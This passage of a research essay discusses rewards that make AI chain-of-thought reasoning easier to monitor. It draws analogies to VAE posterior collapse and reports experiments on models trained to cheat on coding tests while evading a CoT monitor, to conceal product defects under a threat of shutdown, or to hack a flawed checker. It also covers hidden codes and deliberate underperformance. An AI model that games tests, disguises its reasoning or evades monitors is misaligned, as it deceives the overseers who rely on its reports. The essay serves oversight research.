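Neither method ensures that the encoder meets the minimum with useful information. For example, an encoder could meet a minimum of 0.46 bits by always returning a mean of 0 and a σ of 0.5, which carries no information about the input. The encoder can also meet the minimum with information that the decoder ignores, because both methods measure only the encoder's output. The decoder will use *z* only if this improves the reconstruction, and a strong sequential decoder may gain very little from it.

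### Rewarding the information itself

A more selective remedy adds a reward for mutual information to the ELBO. Using the split that Hoffman and Johnson derived, a reward with weight *w* gives

E_q[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − (1 − *w*) *I*(*x*; *z*) − KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

At *w* = 1, the objective no longer penalizes information but still penalizes mismatch with the prior as much as before. This addresses the case where models with and without *z* fit the data equally well, so the ELBO does not distinguish between them.

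The difficulty is in measuring the information. A common shortcut uses the encoder's average KL divergence as the estimate, but then the reward cancels part of the KL term and the objective is the same as one with β = 1 − *w*. Melis and colleagues instead estimate how far the true posterior is from the prior, reusing several latent samples that the training already draws. By Bayes' rule,

KL(*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) = average of log [*p*(*x*|*z*) / *p*(*x*)]

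where the average is over the true posterior. If the decoder ignores *z*, the ratio is always 1 and the quantity is zero, whatever the encoder writes. So information that the decoder doesn't use can't earn this reward. On artificial data and language modelling, Melis and colleagues report no posterior collapse and a much better trade-off between using the latent variable and fitting the data, although some trade-off remained.

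### The same reward for a chain of thought

Bakker and Anwar train reasoning models with nearly the same quantity. For a question *x*, a CoT *c* and an output *y*, the information that the CoT carries about the output, beyond what the question already reveals, is

*I*(*y*; *c*|*x*) = average of log [π(*y*|*x*, *c*) / π(*y*|*x*)]

where π is the model. The denominator involves every CoT the model might write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Instead, the method samples *n* CoTs for the same question, each with its output, and averages over them. The reward for the *i*-th pair is

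*r*ᵢ = (1/|*y*ᵢ|) { log π(*y*ᵢ|*x*, *c*ᵢ) − log [(1/*n*) Σₖ π(*y*ᵢ|*x*, *c*ₖ)] }

where |*y*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Reinforcement learning usually samples a group of attempts anyway, so this needs little extra sampling.

Suppose the coding agent writes four CoTs. In two it plans to repair the function, and in the other two it plans to rewrite the tests. The probability that it then rewrites the tests is 0.9 after a CoT that plans a rewrite and 0.1 after one that plans a repair, an average of 0.5. If the agent plans a rewrite and carries it out, its reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, ignoring the division by length. If it plans a repair but rewrites the tests, its reward is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.3 bits. If the probability were 0.5 after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero.

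The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so it needs neither a monitor nor labels for good and bad behaviour. In an earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues justified this by splitting the information. If *m* is a property of the output that a monitor wants to detect, such as cheating, then

*I*(*y*; *c*|*x*) = *I*(*m*; *c*|*x*) + *I*(*y*; *c*|*x*, *m*)

Anything the CoT reveals about cheating is therefore part of what it reveals about the output. But a CoT could reveal more about the output without revealing more about cheating, for example by becoming more informative only about the agent's variable names. Anwar and colleagues can rule out harm only by assuming that training adds relevant information and never removes any, which they acknowledge isn't guaranteed.

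The reward also can't make a CoT necessary. For the model that always answers 408, every CoT gives the output the same probability, so the reward is zero. The reward also measures how well the CoT explains whatever output the model gives, so it can't distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance when both produce the same wrong answer.

Bakker and Anwar add two safeguards. They cap the rewards for each question at the 75th percentile, so training concentrates on the less informative CoTs. They also limit how far π(*y*|*x*, *c*), the model's response to a given CoT, can move from the starting model's response. This discourages the model from giving an old phrase a new private meaning. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does.

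The reward applies only to the CoT tokens, and the limit applies only to the output tokens. This resembles the extra encoder updates, because training improves how the model writes the CoT while keeping how it reads the CoT almost fixed. Writing and reading share one set of weights, so the separation isn't complete.

### Three damaged models

To test the method, Bakker and Anwar made models harder to monitor in three ways, then tried to make them easier to monitor again. They compared the results with those of a simpler treatment that rewarded each additional CoT token, because *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor.

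They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to write shorter CoTs on graduate-level science questions. The length penalty applied only when every sampled answer to a question was correct. Even so, the median CoT on held-out science questions fell from 881 tokens to 261, and its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. A language model scored monitorability based on whether each CoT was understandable and contained the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

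Repair training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on exam questions in many subjects and 24% on competition mathematics. The paper's summary that training recovers "most or all" of the loss therefore overstates the results for this model. The length reward did about as well here, so the improvement may come largely from restoring text that the compression had removed.

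The second model was a small Qwen model trained to pass visible coding tests without alerting a CoT monitor. The third was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B. Its developers had fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on documents describing a CoT monitor and the threat of shutdown. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model learned to disguise its own.

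| Measure | Damaged model | After information reward | After length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: cheats | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Coding: passes all tests, including hidden ones | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Coding: share of cheating the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Support: denies a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Support: refuses to answer | 27.1% | 0.8% | 67.1% |
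| Support: share of denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

On coding, the monitor still misses more than 60% of the cheating. But undetected cheating falls from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, mostly because the repaired model cheats less. The damaged model could already follow an honest plan, but it had stopped writing one. When Bakker and Anwar gave it the repaired model's CoTs, it wrote correct code 47.6% of the time, almost as often as the repaired model did, compared with 12% when it used its own CoTs.

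The length reward shows that a forced minimum has the same weakness in written reasoning. The coding model padded its CoTs by copying in the program it was about to submit. The support model wrote repetitive lists of procedures, and 179 of its 800 responses never finished.

The limit on how the model responds to its CoT can also preserve dishonesty, because the starting model is dishonest. Without the limit, the support model completely stopped denying defects. But removing it also raised false alarms on coding to 20%, cut the share of correct programs to 21%, and lowered accuracy on the science questions from 47% to 27%.

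### Models that nobody had damaged

Bakker and Anwar also applied the reward to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests. A monitor read part of each CoT and predicted whether the reply would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, rose on all three sets, from 64% to 75%, from 68% to 73% and from 65% to 70%. The CoTs became slightly shorter, so longer CoTs don't explain the gains.

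The reward did not make the model rely more on its CoT for these requests, as measured by Bakker and Anwar's Causal Importance of Reasoning score. The same score rose about sixfold for the damaged coding model and nearly threefold for the support model. The monitor seems to have improved on the harmful requests mainly because the model less often planned to comply with one and then refused it. So the reward can make a CoT more informative without making the answer depend more on it.

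On science questions and ethical judgments, the share of CoTs with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose by a few percentage points. The uncertainty ranges before and after training overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence.

In a more ambitious test, Anwar and colleagues tried to bring out reasoning that a model normally leaves unwritten. Before training, Qwen3-32B mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 11.8% of test cases. After training, the rate was 7.2%, 23.0% or 28.1%, depending on the strength of the penalty for changing its outputs. The model also became much less willing to carry out harmful tasks, so the researchers leave open whether training revealed existing thoughts or changed the model's behaviour more broadly. They did only one training run at each penalty strength.

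### Private codes and restated answers

In the VAE, information that the decoder doesn't use could satisfy a forced minimum. The reward for CoTs avoids this because it counts only information that changes the model's own output. But it depends only on how the model reads the CoT, so a code that the model understands and people don't would get as high a reward as plain English.

The limit on changed meanings discourages new codes, but not codes that already exist. If two synonyms happen to lead the starting model to different outputs, training can make the model use one or the other more systematically without changing its response to either. Bakker and Anwar say that their method discourages hidden codes but doesn't guarantee their absence. The best evidence that it didn't produce them is that the CoTs became easier for other models, acting as monitors and judges, to interpret after training.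 This shows only that some of the added information is readable. Paraphrasing the CoTs, as Liu and colleagues did, would test for hidden codes more directly.

Restating the answer early is an easier way to earn the reward. Bakker and Anwar measured this on 50 science questions by scoring altered CoTs while keeping the final answer fixed.

| What the model reads before answering | Reward (thousandths of a nat per output token) |
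|---|---|
| Its own CoT | 100 |
| The answer alone | 103 |
| Its own CoT followed by the answer | 105 |
| An unrelated CoT followed by the answer | −106 |

The first three figures each have a standard error of more than 9, so the reward hardly distinguishes a full derivation from a bare answer. All four versions also stayed within the permitted divergence. Something other than a clear preference in the reward kept the models writing derivations. Bakker and Anwar suggest it was a habit from pretraining.

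They found copied answers in up to 15% of CoTs on the compression and safety tests, and in 35% on coding. Copying doesn't explain the improvement in monitoring. Deleting the copies only reduced the share of cheating that the coding monitor caught from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among CoTs that had never contained a copy, it caught 27%. On the question-answering and safety tests, however, their detector matched only the complete final response, so it would miss an answer restated in other words.

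### Whether to optimise the CoT at all

OpenAI's rule is to reward outcomes and leave the CoT unsupervised. OpenAI argues that this teaches a model to treat its CoT as a private space, where nobody will punish it for "thought crimes". An unsupervised CoT is also useful as a kind of held-out test, because reasoning that looks good is better evidence if the model was never trained to make it look good. Any reward for the CoT weakens that argument. It can also teach a model to hide its cheating, as happened with the agents that learned to cheat silently when a monitor's verdict affected their reward.

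Leaving the CoT alone can work, since ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes makes CoTs easier to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that these gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and that allowing longer contexts during training sometimes reduced the gains even as performance improved. Developers of leading models may well want both hard tasks and longer contexts.

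Other experiments suggest that the rule isn't enough. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on hard mathematics problems with a flawed checker that accepted any negative number. No reward depended on the CoT, but the model learned to write what looked like honest working and then give a negative answer. In one example from training that also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor, the model reached 1/2 in its CoT but answered −50. Adding the information reward to that training prevented the cheating from emerging. The prompt hinted at the flaw, so the experiment shows that the CoT and the answer can diverge without pressure on the CoT, but not how often they would.

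*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways rewarding only the output can change the CoT. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to writing safe-looking CoTs. Because the output follows the CoT, a safe-looking CoT can also make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both the CoT and the output. Two changes to training that target these effects improved the balance between monitorability and task performance.

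Bakker and Anwar conclude that developers should train for monitorability as they train for other desirable traits. They propose this in addition to current protections, and they keep part of OpenAI's rule, because their reward doesn't penalise any particular thought or identify a monitor to evade. Pachocki hopes that a better understanding of how training objectives interact will lead to ways to improve monitorability. The remaining disagreement is whether a reward that ignores the CoT's content is safe enough to apply to the CoT.

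*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* suggests that the effect of RL training on the CoT depends on whether the rewards for the CoT and the output conflict. Bakker and Anwar's repair stage has no task reward, so this conflict can't arise during that stage, but it could if ordinary training resumed afterwards. They say no one has yet shown that the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion, particularly as models get better at working without a CoT.

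The case against relying on the rule alone is now fairly strong, but applying this reward to a leading model is much harder to justify, because the largest model in the experiments had 120 billion parameters and the damage was artificial. A cautious developer could apply the reward in a separate final stage and keep a copy of the model from before that stage. Comparing the two models' CoTs could show whether the reward had made the CoTs reveal more or had only made them sound more reassuring.

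The table compares the VAE remedies with their nearest counterparts for written reasoning. Some of the counterparts are loose.

| VAE remedy | Cause it addresses | Counterpart for a CoT | Evidence there | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | Accidental collapse early in training | Penalise length only once the model answers reliably | CoTs still became less monitorable | The loss returns when the penalty applies |
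| KL weight below one | Price of using the channel | Apply less pressure to shorten CoTs | Half as many steps of compression caused a little over half the loss | Longer CoTs cost more to run |
| Free bits and δ-VAE | Price of using the channel | Reward longer CoTs | Worked about as well as the information reward after compression, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheating in the coding test | Padding |
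| Mutual-information terms | Objective has no preference for using the channel | Reward CoTs that are informative about the output | Better monitoring of damaged and undamaged models | Private codes and restated answers |
| Extra encoder updates | Encoder lags behind the true posterior | Train the CoT while holding the response to it nearly fixed | Tested only as part of the information reward | Shared weights let one change affect the other |
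| Variance equalisation | Noise hides the signal | Reduce slips in the CoT | None | Cleaner text that the answer still bypasses |
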